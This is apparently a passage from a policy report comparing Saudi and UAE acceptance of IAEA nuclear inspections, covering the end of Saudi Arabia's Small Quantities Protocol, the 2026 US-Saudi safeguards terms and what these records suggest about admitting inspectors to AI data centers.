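The plain text of the Saudi CSA does not seem to require the government to declare a mill that only made ordinary yellowcake, although the Congressional Research Service states that the agreement requires it to declare an ore mill. Article 32 excludes material "in mining or ore processing activities" from safeguards, and the full procedures start only when uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant. Saudi Arabia would still have to report yellowcake that it exported to a non-nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use. The AP would require it to declare the mill, because the AP covers uranium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore.

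An undeclared site would also be hard to reach under the full CSA. On ad hoc and routine visits, inspectors may go only to places where the state's initial report, or a visit connected with it, indicates nuclear material, or to points agreed in advance. The IAEA would have to request a special inspection and obtain Saudi consent to enter anywhere else. A disagreement could go to the Board or to arbitrators, and the Board could demand access if it considered the case urgent. These steps would take time, which the state could use to clean up the site.

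No one has shown that Saudi Arabia broke the NPT. The Arms Control Association, a sharp critic of Saudi nuclear policy, finds no evidence of a violation or of illicit nuclear work. That finding matters, but it would carry more weight in Jordan, where inspectors were already looking. The reports of a uranium mill are best treated as unresolved. Even if Saudi Arabia built a mill, it would not have been a weapons plant, and a state may lawfully process its own uranium ore.

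### How the exemption ended

At the IAEA's annual General Conference on 25 September 2023, Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom had decided to rescind the SQP, but he gave no date for doing so. The agency had been demanding this change for years, according to a Reuters report in The Algemeiner, *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*.

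Saudi Arabia did not submit its formal request until July 2024, about ten months after the announcement. On 7 August it accepted an international agreement that gives IAEA staff legal protection while working in the country. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, called this a notable advance in Saudi willingness to accept oversight. That seems generous, since Saudi Arabia had been committed to giving inspectors the same protection since 2009 under Part I of the CSA.

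In September 2024 the prince told the next General Conference that Saudi Arabia was working with the IAEA on the remaining arrangements and aimed to finish by the end of December, as VOA's *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024) reported. In early December, Grossi said the kingdom had made the necessary preparations, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia on track to tighten nuclear oversight* (2024). The SQP ended on 31 December, when an exchange of letters between Saudi Arabia and the IAEA took effect.

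Preparation explains some of the delay. Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University in Riyadh, writes that the country needed regulations, a national accounting system for nuclear material, a first inventory, trained staff and controls on nuclear trade before it could apply full safeguards. The UAE took about eight years from founding its regulator to starting full safeguards. Saudi Arabia founded its regulator in March 2018 and gave up the SQP less than seven years later, so by that measure it was slightly faster.

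One plausible reason the decision came in 2023 is that the reactor was nearly complete by then. Henderson (2023), in *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections*, quotes the Saudi statement, and the Washington Institute, which published his analysis, presents the move as in effect a concession in talks on normalizing relations with Israel. The two explanations are compatible. Saudi Arabia would soon have had to give up the exemption anyway to run the reactor, so it could offer the change as a concession while giving up little more.

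Saudi Arabia signed its CSA in 2005 and brought it into force in 2009, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/746. The notice of the 2024 change, IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024), has the same number with a suffix and announces only the end of the SQP. Press accounts often get this change wrong. The Arms Control Association writes that Saudi Arabia "finally negotiated" a CSA in 2024, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, says the kingdom "recently" signed up to one. The mistake is easy to make because Saudi officials themselves spoke of moving to a full CSA.

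In 2024, Saudi Arabia let inspection rights that it had granted in 2005 take effect. If it had instead signed a CSA that year, it would have accepted a new set of rights. The episode is therefore better evidence that the kingdom eventually carries out old promises than that it would agree to a new kind of inspector.

### Inspections since January 2025

With the SQP gone, the CSA's ordinary reporting and inspection rules apply in full. The agency can send inspectors to verify the Riyadh reactor's design even while the core is empty. The kingdom keeps the usual protections of a host state, such as the right to object to individual inspectors, after which the agency must propose others. If repeated refusals hindered inspections, the director general could take the matter to the Board.

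According to Riyadh Daily, Prince Abdulaziz has said that Saudi Arabia has fully implemented the CSA since early 2025. There appears to be no public count of inspections to confirm this. The IAEA's account of its work up to June 2025 mentions the end of the Saudi SQP and a new procedure for routinely sending monitoring data from the UAE's reactors, but no visits to Saudi Arabia. The omission is only weak evidence that there were no visits, because such figures rarely become public.

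The reactor was complete but still had no fuel in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Unless Saudi holdings of nuclear material have grown a great deal since 2018, a low number of visits would not indicate obstruction.

Senior Saudi officials have stayed in touch with the IAEA. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA discuss nuclear safety and non-proliferation* (2026) reported that Grossi met the Saudi energy and foreign ministers in Riyadh in 2026 to discuss safety, non-proliferation and the national nuclear program. TRT Haber's *Suudi Arabistan, Medine'de uranyum konsantrasyonları içeren 110 milyon ton cevher keşfetti* (2026) reported that Prince Abdulaziz told the General Conference that September that his country was not running its program in isolation or deep inside mountains. In the same speech, he announced that 110 million tons of ore containing uranium had been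 discovered near Medina. If Saudi Arabia mines it, the work will fall largely within the gap that Article 32 leaves.

Grossi spoke of inspections mainly in the future tense. In November 2026 he told reporters that "we will be there" once Saudi Arabia starts to develop nuclear power, according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*. He was welcoming the extra inspection terms Saudi Arabia had accepted in its agreement with the United States.

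### Evasion or ordinary use of an exemption

The argument that Saudi Arabia was evading inspections rests on a series of choices. In 2005 it turned down requests to allow even some monitoring. It then kept the 1974 text for almost 16 years, although a simple exchange of letters would have replaced it. During that time it started building a reactor and announced plans for a complete fuel cycle. In 2018 the crown prince said that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible", and in 2019 a Saudi energy minister said the kingdom wanted to enrich its own uranium. Saudi Arabia also refused to accept the AP during years of talks with Washington.

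Saudi Arabia's use of the SQP may have been innocent. It appears to have qualified for the exemption, since it had no fueled reactor and nobody has shown that its holdings exceeded the limits. Dozens of other states used the same SQP, including some with no apparent interest in weapons. The UAE probably kept the old version for more than 13 years, and few people now call the UAE evasive. Saudi Arabia also gave up its SQP before it had to, while its reactor was still empty, whereas the UAE's lapsed only when Barakah was about to receive fuel.

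Up to about 2018, the innocent explanation is enough to account for Saudi Arabia's record. A country with almost no nuclear material gains little from inspections, and its officials have other priorities. That explanation is harder to accept after the reactor launch. The revised SQP would have required an initial report and perhaps an occasional visit, a small burden for a state planning two large power reactors. The UAE had accepted the AP long before it loaded any fuel, so a Gulf state that wanted to reassure its neighbors had a nearby example to follow.

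A government can dislike inspections without having anything to hide. Saudi Arabia may have seen no reason to give up its exemption early when others wanted it gone and might offer something in return. That would explain both the long delay and the absence of any proven violation. But this is a guess about motives, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly explained its reasons in enough detail to test it.

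## The inspection terms Saudi Arabia accepted in 2026

The agreement Saudi Arabia signed with the United States in July 2026 is better evidence of what the kingdom will tolerate than the end of its Small Quantities Protocol, because no earlier promise obliged it to accept these terms. The kingdom agreed to let IAEA inspectors make short-notice visits and take environmental samples, two of the main powers in the Additional Protocol, but only at "covered sites", the places in Saudi Arabia where US-Saudi nuclear cooperation occurs.

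### The package sent to Congress

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman signed two agreements, according to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The first, a 123 agreement with a 30-year term, would let American companies sell nuclear technology to the kingdom. The second, a bilateral safeguards agreement, sets out the extra inspection rights and leaves the IAEA to exercise them. They signed the 123 agreement on 20 and 22 July, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026).

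President Donald Trump sent the texts to Congress on 24 August in a package now known as House Document 119-191, which includes an unclassified assessment of the proliferation risks. Congress also received two side letters on implementation, which remain classified. The Arms Control Association expects them to cover enrichment and the role of American suppliers, but they could also contain details that affect inspections.

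People following the talks did not expect the package to include the Additional Protocol. The administration had told Congress in November 2025 that a bilateral agreement would replace it, after Saudi refusals had held up a deal for more than a decade. Cooperation cannot start until the IAEA's Board of Governors has approved the bilateral safeguards agreement and the agreement is in place.

### What Saudi Arabia must declare

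Saudi Arabia would owe the IAEA its first declarations within 180 days and an update every year. According to the Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, they must include:

- a list of covered sites, and a description of each building where cooperation occurs, including its "use, contents and activities"
- fuel-cycle research at covered sites
- the manufacture of nuclear equipment and materials connected with the 123 agreement, and the scale of that work
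- nuclear imports from the United States and where they are, and exports of material that the agreement covers
- a ten-year plan for fuel-cycle activities

Almost everything on this list applies only to the US-Saudi cooperation. The ten-year plan may be an exception, since the association describes it without that limit. If the plan does cover the whole country, Saudi Arabia would have to list any project with China or Russia in it, and the agency would at least know what to ask about.

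According to the association's summary, Saudi Arabia must declare research that involves nuclear material. The AP instead requires states to declare fuel-cycle research that involves none, because a CSA already covers the material itself. Either the summary is missing a "not", or this declaration adds little to Saudi Arabia's existing obligations.

### What inspectors may do

The IAEA can ask to see any place on a covered site to verify a declaration or settle a question about whether it is correct and complete. The agency must give "at least 24 hours" notice, or "at least 2 hours" when inspectors are already on a covered site, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Saudi Arabia must help the agency take "location-specific environmental samples". The agency decides how often to visit but must keep visits to the minimum the agreement's purpose requires.

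If a visit does not settle the question, the United States and Saudi Arabia must "immediately consult" the agency about how to resolve it "without delay". The clause does not state any right for inspectors to visit other locations.

The terms also involve the United States, whereas under an Additional Protocol the state and the IAEA deal with each other directly. American involvement could help inspectors, because Washington could threaten to withhold exports. It could also hinder them if an American government cared more about its relations with Riyadh than about an unexplained sample.

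| | Additional Protocol | Bilateral safeguards agreement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for declarations | Mostly 180 days, then yearly updates | 180 days, then yearly updates |
| Fuel-cycle plans | Next ten years | Next ten years |
| Buildings | Every building on a nuclear site | Buildings where US-Saudi cooperation occurs |
| Equipment manufacture | Listed items such as centrifuges, anywhere in the country | Only work connected with the 123 agreement |
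| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on site (less in exceptional cases) | At least 24 hours, or at least two hours if inspectors are already on site |
| Environmental sampling | At any location the agency names, and over wide areas if the Board approves | At specific locations on covered sites |
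| Visits to undeclared places | Possible through complementary access | No stated right |
| If a visit leaves a question open | The agency can seek access elsewhere | Consultation with Saudi Arabia and the United States |

The notice periods are almost the same as those in the Additional Protocol. The wording that Reuters quotes doesn't allow notice of less than two hours, which the Protocol permits in exceptional cases, but this is a small loss. The terms differ far more on where inspectors can go, because Saudi Arabia accepted the short notice and the sampling only at sites on a list that it shares with Washington.

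Without an Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia could pass every visit under this agreement and still not receive the broader conclusion that the UAE received for 2022.

### Places the extra rights would miss

There may be no covered sites yet because cooperation has not begun. The research reactor in Riyadh was an Argentine project, so it would presumably stay under the ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement unless US-Saudi work moved there.

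The two planned power reactors are harder to classify. Saudi Arabia has asked for bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. According to the Arms Control Association, the 123 agreement would have Saudi Arabia work with a list of "qualified suppliers", which the two governments could extend to companies outside the United States. A reactor from a company on that list might be a covered site, but a Russian reactor built outside the agreement would not be.

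Uranium mining and milling would probably stay outside the inspection terms if Saudi Arabia did the work alone. The IAEA might also learn nothing about earlier mining work, which the association says could leave gaps in its picture of Saudi ore stocks. How much this matters depends partly on how easily the uranium can be mined. Prince Abdulaziz has announced a large discovery near Medina, but a 2022 joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described Saudi deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. A government that wanted uranium for a weapon might still pay the extra cost.

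A Saudi enrichment plant built without American help would be the most serious omission. The CSA would still require Saudi Arabia to declare the plant and admit inspectors to account for its uranium. But the agency would have no short-notice right to see the rest of the site, and no right to visit a workshop elsewhere that made the centrifuges. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, also notes that the new verification terms would not cover future Saudi facilities outside the 123 agreement.

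The terms are weakest for undeclared sites. Suppose the agency received a tip about an undeclared warehouse. Under an AP, it could name the location and ask to take samples there. Under the bilateral safeguards agreement, it could inspect covered sites for related traces and then consult, but inspecting the warehouse itself would require a special inspection under the CSA.

### How enrichment shaped the terms

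The bilateral safeguards agreement concentrates on conversion (turning yellowcake into gas), enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. It covers them because the 123 agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, an option the UAE gave up in 2009.

Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium supplied under the agreement, or produced with equipment supplied under it, only after the two governments completed a two-year joint study and agreed in writing. The study must consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards. Enrichment would be limited to 5% at first, and the limit could rise to 20% after a second study. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

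According to press reports, Americans might build and run the plant as a "black box" to keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuge technology. This would be hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia's duty to declare the contents of every building, because it would have to describe equipment it is not supposed to understand. The Arms Control Association lists that declaration among the ways information could leak. The Saudi CSA requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns, but that requirement does not cover what Saudi officials learn while preparing a declaration. An American-run data center in the kingdom could raise the same problem, though this is an inference.

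According to Davenport, *The Wall Street Journal* has also reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another country after ten years if the joint study advised against it. If so, the agreement would not cover the plant that most needed extra inspection. The classified letters may contain the actual terms.

### The case that undeclared activity stays out of reach

The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) urges Congress to block the deal or attach conditions to it. The association accepts that the bilateral safeguards agreement goes further than the CSA. It objects that the extra powers do little to uncover a secret site, though they make it harder for Saudi Arabia to divert material from a site that inspectors already know. The administration's assessment supports this reading, since it describes the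 purpose as "added confidence against the possible diversion of material".

In its 1 September analysis, the association wrote that the agreement did not "appear" to allow complementary access to undeclared sites. By 16 September it had dropped the qualification. The firmer version is probably right, because Reuters, which saw the text separately, also reported that the agreement allows snap inspections only at declared sites.

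Iraq's history supports the association's choice of problem, since inspectors there were also checking known sites. The question is more than hypothetical for Saudi Arabia. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that a US intelligence assessment in September 2026 concluded that Riyadh has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. That assessment concerns intentions, however, and the Arms Control Association says Saudi Arabia currently has no means of producing weapons material.

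The association also worries that other countries could cite the Saudi terms to justify refusing an AP. Washington has rarely made nuclear agreements without one, though it did so with India, Argentina and Brazil.

### The case that the text is better than reported

In July, Richard Nephew, a former US official who works on nonproliferation, relied on press accounts and thought Congress should probably seek amendments to the agreement. He changed his mind when he saw the text. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) finds that the signed agreement handles enrichment reasonably well.

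He stresses that the joint study covers conversion as well as enrichment, so Saudi Arabia could not freely build up a large stock of gas that might feed a secret plant. He also points to a ban on transferring "restricted data", a category in US law that includes information on how to produce weapons material. The ban would make it illegal for Americans to explain to Saudi staff how an enrichment plant works. He thinks Washington has in effect gained a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, because so much of the agreement depends on US consent, including the choice of sites for nuclear facilities.

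These are good points, but they are mostly about what Saudi Arabia could build. They would reduce the hidden activity that inspectors might have to find, but would not give inspectors anywhere new to look. Nephew lists Saudi cheating and the precedent for other countries as remaining problems, so he is closer to the Arms Control Association than his title suggests.

The argument about conversion does not seem to cover uranium that Saudi Arabia mined at home and processed in equipment from elsewhere. The consent rule that the Arms Control Association quotes applies to uranium transferred under the agreement or produced by equipment transferred under it. Nephew reads the 5% enrichment cap as applying "in any event", which may be broader, but it is unclear whether the cap would bind a plant built with no American involvement.

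### What Grossi has said

In September, Grossi said that for sensitive activities the agency would have powers "very, very similar" to those in an AP, according to Murphy (2026), a Reuters report, but he did not elaborate. At a press conference in November, he called the agreement "a very satisfactory outcome". Reuters reported that he also said there that "the AP provides more access" and that perhaps Saudi Arabia would have one in the future.

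His September comparison is fair for an enrichment plant at a covered site, where the Additional Protocol's notice periods would apply and inspectors could take samples. It would be misleading if applied to the whole country, but he limited it to sensitive activities.

Grossi knows the practical value of these powers better than almost anyone, but he has reasons to be polite. Reuters notes that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs at least the acquiescence of the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council. His agency also has to work with Saudi Arabia whatever Congress decides, which gives him another reason to avoid public criticism. His concession that the AP gives more access therefore deserves more weight than his praise, because it did nothing to please either government.

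### Where they disagree on fact

The Arms Control Association and Grossi agree that the Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access. The quoted text limits the short-notice visits to covered sites.

Grossi's November statement to the Board creates one apparent conflict. He said the agency would have "access to any sites for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing", according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* (2026). If "any sites" meant every such site in the kingdom, an enrichment plant built with Chinese help would be open to short-notice visits, and one of the critics' main objections would fail.

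The text limits enrichment and reprocessing to covered sites only for activities "undertaken pursuant to the Nuclear Cooperation Agreement", according to the longer quotation from the Arms Control Association. The restriction therefore does not apply to a plant outside the cooperation. Reuters leaves this qualification out of its summary, which makes the restriction sound like a promise not to enrich or reprocess anywhere else.

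Grossi may have meant only sites under the agreement. He may also have been counting other promises, because he told reporters that Saudi Arabia had accepted "additional verification measures on a voluntary basis". Neither he nor the Saudi government appears to have said publicly what those measures are. If they include visits beyond the covered sites, the gap is smaller than the text implies. But Saudi Arabia could end a voluntary measure more easily than an inspection right set by treaty.

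The reach of the American veto also depends partly on how much of Saudi Arabia's nuclear program runs through the 123 agreement. If all of it did, the agreement would cover nearly every site, and the veto's limit to covered sites would matter mainly for deliberate cheating. If the kingdom kept working with other suppliers, the covered sites could be a small part of the program. The Arms Control Association presumes that existing cooperation with other states would continue, and Chinese specialists have already helped Saudi Arabia explore for uranium. The side letters might settle this question too.

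### Where they disagree on what matters

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people compare the terms with different things. The Arms Control Association compares them with the Additional Protocol, Nephew with the leaks that preceded the text, and Grossi largely with an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement. Each assessment is reasonable by its own standard, so the critics can be right that the terms leave out a great deal while Grossi is right to want what they include.

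Some of the politicians' claims are harder to defend. Davenport reports Wright's claim that the deal upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", but most states have already accepted a higher standard of inspection under the Additional Protocol. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican who defends the deal, said "we would know if there were anything different going on", according to *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. That would be a reasonable hope at covered sites. Elsewhere, the IAEA would depend on the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the Americans would depend on their own intelligence.

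The Arms Control Association's objection is mainly a warning about what could happen after the next few years. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and the first joint study would take two years. The missing inspection rights would matter more once the country had trained staff, its own uranium and perhaps a centrifuge industry. By then the United States would have less to offer in return for an Additional Protocol, which is a strong reason to ask for one now.

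### Where the agreement stands

In October the two governments asked the IAEA to take the steps needed to carry out the inspection terms. The Board of Governors approved the text after Grossi's 18 November press conference, according to diplomats cited by Reuters.

A 123 agreement of this kind takes effect after a 90-day congressional review unless lawmakers block it. Only days of continuous session count, so the review runs to 14 December. On 15 October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block the deal (Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Congressional aides expected a close vote in the Senate. The House would also have to pass the resolution, and Trump could veto it.

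The Senate vote was still pending on 4 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and AGSI expects that the next Congress could make implementation difficult even if the deal survives the vote. Lawmakers could, for instance, make exports conditional on a Saudi Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress attached nonproliferation conditions to exports to China. Merkley told the Associated Press that the two governments had yet to exchange several documents required for the deal to take effect.

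Trump also set his own condition, writing on 23 July that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE and Bahrain recognized Israel. The signed text does not require this, but the White House has kept to the demand. Saudi Arabia has long insisted on a path to Palestinian statehood first, which Israel's government rejects, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Saudi officials have avoided arguing with Trump about the demand in public.

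If the deal collapses over Israel, there will probably be no sites to inspect under these terms. The Saudi signature would still be useful evidence, because the kingdom agreed to fast and fairly intrusive inspections at places it had chosen to share with a supplier. No inspector has yet used the new rights, so nobody knows how Saudi officials would behave if one arrived with two hours' notice.

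## The view that each state has a settled attitude to inspection

One explanation for the two records is that each government has a lasting attitude to inspectors. On this view, the UAE treats openness as a way to gain standing and foreign technology, while Saudi Arabia sees inspections as a limit on its sovereignty and on its options if Iran builds a nuclear weapon. If so, each state's nuclear record should be a fairly good guide to whether it would let inspectors into AI data centers, because the same government would decide.

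The view fits most of the main events. The UAE accepted the Additional Protocol (AP) before it had a reactor and has defended it ever since. In 2005, Saudi Arabia took the narrowest inspection terms available, and it kept them for almost 16 years. It also turned down the AP for more than a decade, which is the best evidence for the view because the refusal held up a nuclear deal with Washington.

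### The reasons each government gives

In a May 2025 speech, the UAE Mission to the UN argued that states need the AP to give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and that this assurance builds confidence in their programs. It urged every NPT member without an AP to adopt one promptly, a group that included Saudi Arabia, though the Mission did not name it. The Mission did name Iran, saying that its decision to stop applying its AP had badly damaged international confidence. In a separate speech on a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, the Mission held up the IAEA's verification system and the AP as an example for the whole region.

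This lobbying suggests that the UAE sees the AP as more than a condition it once accepted to get reactors. But speeches take little effort, and a state that has accepted a burden benefits if its neighbors have to accept it too.

Saudi Arabia's stated objection is a legal one. Its delegate Sarah Al-Quba'a told a treaty meeting in spring 2025, "We reject additional conditions outside the framework of the NPT," according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia reaffirms right to peaceful nuclear energy under NPT framework* (2025). The kingdom also asked countries with advanced nuclear technology to remove barriers for states that comply with their comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs). Since the NPT requires a CSA but leaves the Additional Protocol (AP) voluntary, Saudi Arabia is in effect arguing that a state with a CSA has already done enough.

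Saudi delegates took the same position at the UN conference on the proposed Middle East zone. In November 2024 and again a year later, they rejected measures beyond existing international obligations and added that nothing said there could be final while Israel stayed away, according to UNIDIR's *Statement by Saudi Arabia at the Fifth Session of the Conference* and *Statement by Saudi Arabia at the Sixth Session of the Conference*. Israel has never joined the NPT and keeps nuclear facilities outside comprehensive safeguards, so the Saudis can fairly complain that others want more from a treaty member than from a non-member.

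The argument goes back at least to June 2005, when European Union diplomats in Riyadh asked for a gesture of good faith. Saudi Arabia replied that it would accept special investigations only if the other exempted countries did the same, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. An EU memo quoted by Fox News records a similar answer from Prince Turki bin Mohammed, the deputy foreign minister, who said he would provide more information "only if all other parties" did.

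Saudi Arabia may also have declined the AP because of Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that if Iran obtained a nuclear weapon, "we will have to get one", according to Semafor. An AP would make a secret weapons program harder to hide, so a government that wanted to keep that option would have a motive to refuse it. Saudi officials do not appear to have given this as their reason, so the link is an inference, though an obvious one.

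### Statements that conduct does not match

Saudi Arabia's demand for equal treatment was hard to satisfy. If every other exempted state had to accept the stricter exemption first, the kingdom could hold out indefinitely as long as one other state did. Many of those states did later accept it, but Saudi Arabia kept the old exemption until the end of 2024. Either equal treatment was not its only reason, or it meant literally that every other state had to go first.

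The refusal in 2005 may also have been less firm than it looked. One EU diplomat told Dawn that the Saudis were prepared to state that they would allow inspections beyond what their Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) required, though how intrusive these would be was unclear. After the signing, the Saudi ambassador in Vienna, Omar Kurdi, said the kingdom would tell the IAEA about its use of nuclear energy in industry and research, according to Arab News' *Nuclear Pact Was Signed at Riyadh's Initiative* (2005). Neither remark is reported to have led to inspections. Still, the remarks sound more like those of a government seeking acceptable terms than of one opposed to inspectors on principle.

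The 2026 agreement with the United States is a much bigger problem for the view. Fourteen months after Al-Quba'a rejected conditions outside the NPT, Saudi Arabia signed an agreement with many such conditions, including short-notice visits and environmental sampling. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that it had "been possible to introduce" the extra powers during consultations. Grossi still called the AP the "ideal setup", but by his account the government was open to negotiation.

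A defender of the view could reply that Saudi Arabia objects only to conditions that others impose, and that it chose these ones freely. That may be true, but then its settled attitude is about who is asking and on what terms, and we can infer much less from it about whether the kingdom will admit an inspector.

Saudi Arabia has also sought the IAEA's help in setting up its own controls. It was one of seven states in the pilot phase of COMPASS, an agency program launched in 2020 that helps national safeguards authorities with training, equipment and legal work, according to an IAEA statement (2025). Jordan was the only other participant from the Middle East. A government that wanted safeguards to fail would have had little reason to ask for this help, although joining a training program is easier than admitting inspectors.

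The UAE's conduct has been more consistent, but only since 2008. Before then, its record was little better than Saudi Arabia's. It began to welcome inspections when it decided to pursue nuclear power, so "two decades" of openness is a slight overstatement.

Official praise for inspections is poor evidence of a state's attitude to them. In April 2026, Qatar called for strengthening the comprehensive safeguards system and the Additional Protocol, although it has no Additional Protocol itself (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar Emphasizes Importance of Strict Implementations of Obligations Arising from Int'l Agreements*, 2026). In 2024, Saudi Gazette reported that a Saudi ambassador had claimed the "highest standards of transparency" for his country's nuclear policy, while the kingdom's small quantities protocol still kept inspectors out.

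### The other Gulf monarchies

The six Gulf monarchies have accepted different levels of inspection, which suggests that they don't share an attitude to inspectors. All six have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), but only the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain had added an Additional Protocol (AP) by September 2025.

Kuwait was the first of the six to sign the AP, on 19 June 2002. This was a week after the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the text and almost seven years before the UAE signed, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Bahrain signed in September 2010, ten months after the Board approved its text.

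Neither country was building a power reactor or had much to gain in nuclear technology, so their APs do not fit the bargain that, on this view, the UAE made. They also had very little for inspectors to look at, which made the AP easy to accept. A government therefore does not need to be unusually open to sign one.

Qatar and Oman weaken the other half of the view. Neither has concluded an AP, yet neither is known to have threatened to match an Iranian bomb, and neither has plans for enrichment. A Gulf state can evidently go without an AP for reasons unrelated to weapons, including lack of interest.

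Oman also shows that even a harmless change can take years. It signed its revised SQP in December 2016, according to the IAEA, but took eight years to notify the agency that it had met its domestic legal requirements, although it had almost no nuclear material. Nobody has suggested that Oman was hiding anything. Saudi Arabia took three and a half years to bring its CSA into force, which is unremarkable by comparison. Delays like these are not necessarily signs of hostility.

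Saudi Arabia's position is uncommon worldwide but quite ordinary in its region. By a count from the IAEA's list, 10 of the 22 Arab League members had an AP in force in September 2025. Egypt, Syria and Lebanon were among those that had not signed one. Worldwide, 137 of the 182 states with a CSA had an AP during 2024, according to the IAEA.

The closest thing to a regional position is a resolution that Middle Eastern states submit to the IAEA's General Conference each year. As UNIDIR notes, it calls on every state in the region to accept full safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The agency's work on this subject began in 1988 with a resolution about Israel, and Arab governments still complain about Israel more than about any other state outside comprehensive safeguards. The Gulf monarchies agree that Israel should admit inspectors, but they have not agreed on how much access inspectors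 should have in their own countries.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because its inspectors visit ordinary factories, and Saudi Arabia has a large chemical industry. On paper, the two states rank in the opposite order from their nuclear safeguards records, since Saudi Arabia ratified the convention in August 1996, before it took effect, and the UAE ratified it in November 2000.

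The convention requires members to declare their relevant plants and accept routine visits to them. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The host may protect sensitive equipment and papers, but it cannot refuse the inspection. Saudi Arabia has therefore accepted the principle of inspections at undeclared sites in the chemical field, although it resists that principle in the nuclear field.

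Saudi Arabia's membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, makes a general Saudi aversion to inspectors unlikely. It fits the kingdom's argument about equal treatment much better, because the convention puts the same duties on all its members, including the United States and China, whereas the NPT treats five nuclear-weapon states differently. Israel signed the convention but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined anyway, so Israel's absence does not always keep Riyadh out of a treaty.

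There are two reasons for caution. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so agreeing to the principle has required very little of governments. Ratification dates also do not show how either country treats inspectors on routine visits, which would be better evidence of how it would treat inspectors at AI data centers.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does fit the view that the UAE is more willing than Saudi Arabia to accept inspection. The UAE ratified it in 2000, while Saudi Arabia had still not signed by 2024. This treaty also puts the same duties on every member, so unequal treatment does not explain the Saudi refusal. Saudi Arabia may instead want to keep its options open against Iran. Yet no government has had to admit an inspector under the treaty, because on-site inspections can begin only once it takes effect, and several states whose ratification it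 requires have not ratified it.

Qatar ratified both treaties in 1997, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and still has no Additional Protocol. A state's support for one kind of inspection is evidently a poor guide to whether it will accept another.

Saudi positions on nuclear treaties have also changed. The kingdom voted in 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and backed the first yearly UN resolutions supporting it, then abstained on them in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Saudi Arabia*. These votes concern disarmament more than inspections, and a state can abstain for many reasons, but they are evidence against the idea that Riyadh settled its nuclear policy long ago and hasn't changed it since.

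### Why two cases cannot separate attitude from circumstance

Three of the six Gulf monarchies had an AP, so if two of the six were picked at random, the chance that only one of them had an AP would be 9 in 15, or 60%. All six governments may have firm attitudes to inspection, but the contrast between the UAE and Saudi Arabia does little to reveal them, because most pairs of Gulf states would show the same contrast.

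The UAE and Saudi Arabia differ in at least four other ways that could explain the contrast between their safeguards records. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence that each state has a settled attitude to inspection than it would be if the two countries were otherwise alike.

| Circumstance | UAE | Saudi Arabia | How it could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Made its main promises in 2008 and 2009, before it had a reactor | Signed its agreement with the United States in 2026, after more than a decade of talks | The two governments faced different expectations and had different examples to follow |
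| Supplier | South Korea, using US-patented technology | The United States, with bids also invited from Russia, China, France and South Korea | A buyer with more choices has less need to accept any one seller's terms |
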